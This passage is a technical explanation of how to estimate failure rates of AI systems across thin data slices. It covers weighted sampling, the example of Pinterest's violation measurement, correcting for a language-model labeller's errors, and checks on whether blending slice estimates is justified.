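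The same method would work for an AI system. Suppose a filter flags 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and the evaluator grades a random 500 from the flagged group and 500 from the rest, finding 50 failures among the flagged conversations and one among the unflagged. Each graded flagged conversation represents 10 conversations and each graded unflagged one represents 190, so the estimated number of failures is 50 × 10 + 190 = 690, a rate of 0.69%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5.1%. The weights remove the bias, but the single unflagged failure accounts for more than a quarter of the estimate. Pinterest checks for days when a few heavily weighted posts dominate the result.

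Using the risk score increased the share of violations in Pinterest's samples 6- to 11-fold for the same number of labels. The company has run the system daily for over a year. It uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each of three example policies, enough to detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. One daily sample provides estimates for many slices, such as country or post age. The results correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues suggest several reasons why reports are incomplete, including that people don't report harmful content they were looking for. Pinterest keeps the actual levels confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

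A language model applies the labels, and its mistakes are a separate problem that random sampling doesn't solve. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable ones, about half of all flags are false. When the evaluator knows the labeller's error rates, the correction is

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate)/(share of violations caught − false alarm rate).

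The labeller's error rates must be measured on the same slice or a very similar one. A labeller that raises more false alarms in Swahili would make the Swahili slice look less safe than it is, and cross-validation would not reveal the error, because the same labeller grades the held-out cases.

### Testing for exchangeability

Even with a fair sample, a good score doesn't show that the slices are exchangeable. One check is to leave out a whole slice and predict it from the others, as Jang did with cities. In the six-slice example, the other five slices predict a failure rate of 1.52% for Swahili general. Allowing for real differences between slices and for sampling error, such predictions would typically miss by about 1.3 percentage points. The observed rate of 4.00% is 2.5 points away, or 1.9 times the typical miss. This is a reason for suspicion but far from proof, because the evaluator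 is checking six slices and has estimated the typical miss from so few.

However, leaving out whole slices is a poor way to choose how strongly to blend. A slice without data gets a weight of zero, so the check tests only the complement. In Dong and Li's simulations, the model that blended too heavily scored better on this check in all 50 surveys. That model made little use of each province's own data, so its predictions hardly changed when the data were removed, while the better model lost information it had been using well. The check does suit a new language or software version, for which the evaluator has no graded cases.

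An evaluator can also plot each slice's residual (its direct estimate minus the complement) against its number of cases. If the slices are exchangeable, the residuals should scatter more widely among small slices but average about zero at every size. In the earlier example with 20 common slices at 1% and 50 rare ones at 4%, the complement was 2.4%. A single rare slice has a standard error of 3.1 points, so its residual alone is weak evidence against exchangeability. But the average residual of all fifty would be about 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.44, which is hard to attribute to chance.

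In PRISM, for example, the quarter of slices with the least precise direct estimates also had the lowest satisfaction, so pulling them towards the overall average would have made them look better than they were. Kawano and colleagues' blend could avoid some of this bias because its complement used the judge's slice averages. The same plot with training data or user numbers instead of slice size would test other suspected causes. With only six slices, the plot is nearly useless, since the two smallest have the highest and lowest observed rates.

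The evaluator can test the blend more directly by recording the blended rates, grading a new random sample, and comparing the two. Because the new sample is independent, the evaluator only needs to subtract the variance of its direct estimates from the squared differences. George and colleagues tested Medicare's model this way and found its error by combining small hospitals, since no single one had enough patients to reveal it.

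The test is weak for a single thin slice. Swahili general's blended rate is 2.38% and its direct estimate is 4.00%, so a new sample of 100 cases favours the blend if it contains three failures or fewer. That happens 78% of the time if the true rate is 2.38%, but also 43% of the time if the true rate is 4.00%. The evaluator would need about 1,250 new cases to choose correctly 95% of the time in both situations, and with that many would hardly need to blend. A change in the system or its users between the two samples would also confuse the result, because a blended rate that was right for the first sample could be wrong for the second.

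### Where the checks run out

All the overall scores are averages over slices, so they can improve even when blending makes the estimate for an unusual slice worse. This would happen to Swahili general if its true rate were above about 4.5%. Dong and Li compared two literacy models on Zambia's 2024 survey. The comparison was inconclusive nationally, but one model clearly pulled the estimates for Lusaka and Copperbelt, the two provinces with the highest literacy, too far towards the average. They point out that weighting the provinces differently could have changed the overall result. The PRISM study weighted slices by their share of traffic, which makes sense for a service as a whole but gives the smallest slices the least influence. An evaluator worried about small languages should weight slices equally or score the small ones separately.

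Scoring small slices separately works only if they contain failures. At a failure rate of 1.72%, half of all slices with 40 cases have none. In Swahili medical, every held-out part has a rate of 0%, so the direct estimate of 0% gets a perfect naive score and the blended rate of 1.48% looks worse. Replacing the slice's own variance with the pooled variance gives debiased scores of 3.2 for the direct estimate and −0.1 for the blend, so the blend now looks better. But the pooled variance comes from the other slices, so this result depends almost entirely on the assumption that Swahili medical has a similar variance.

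Grouping thin slices before scoring them gives the evaluator some failures to work with, but it cannot show which slice in the group is the most dangerous.
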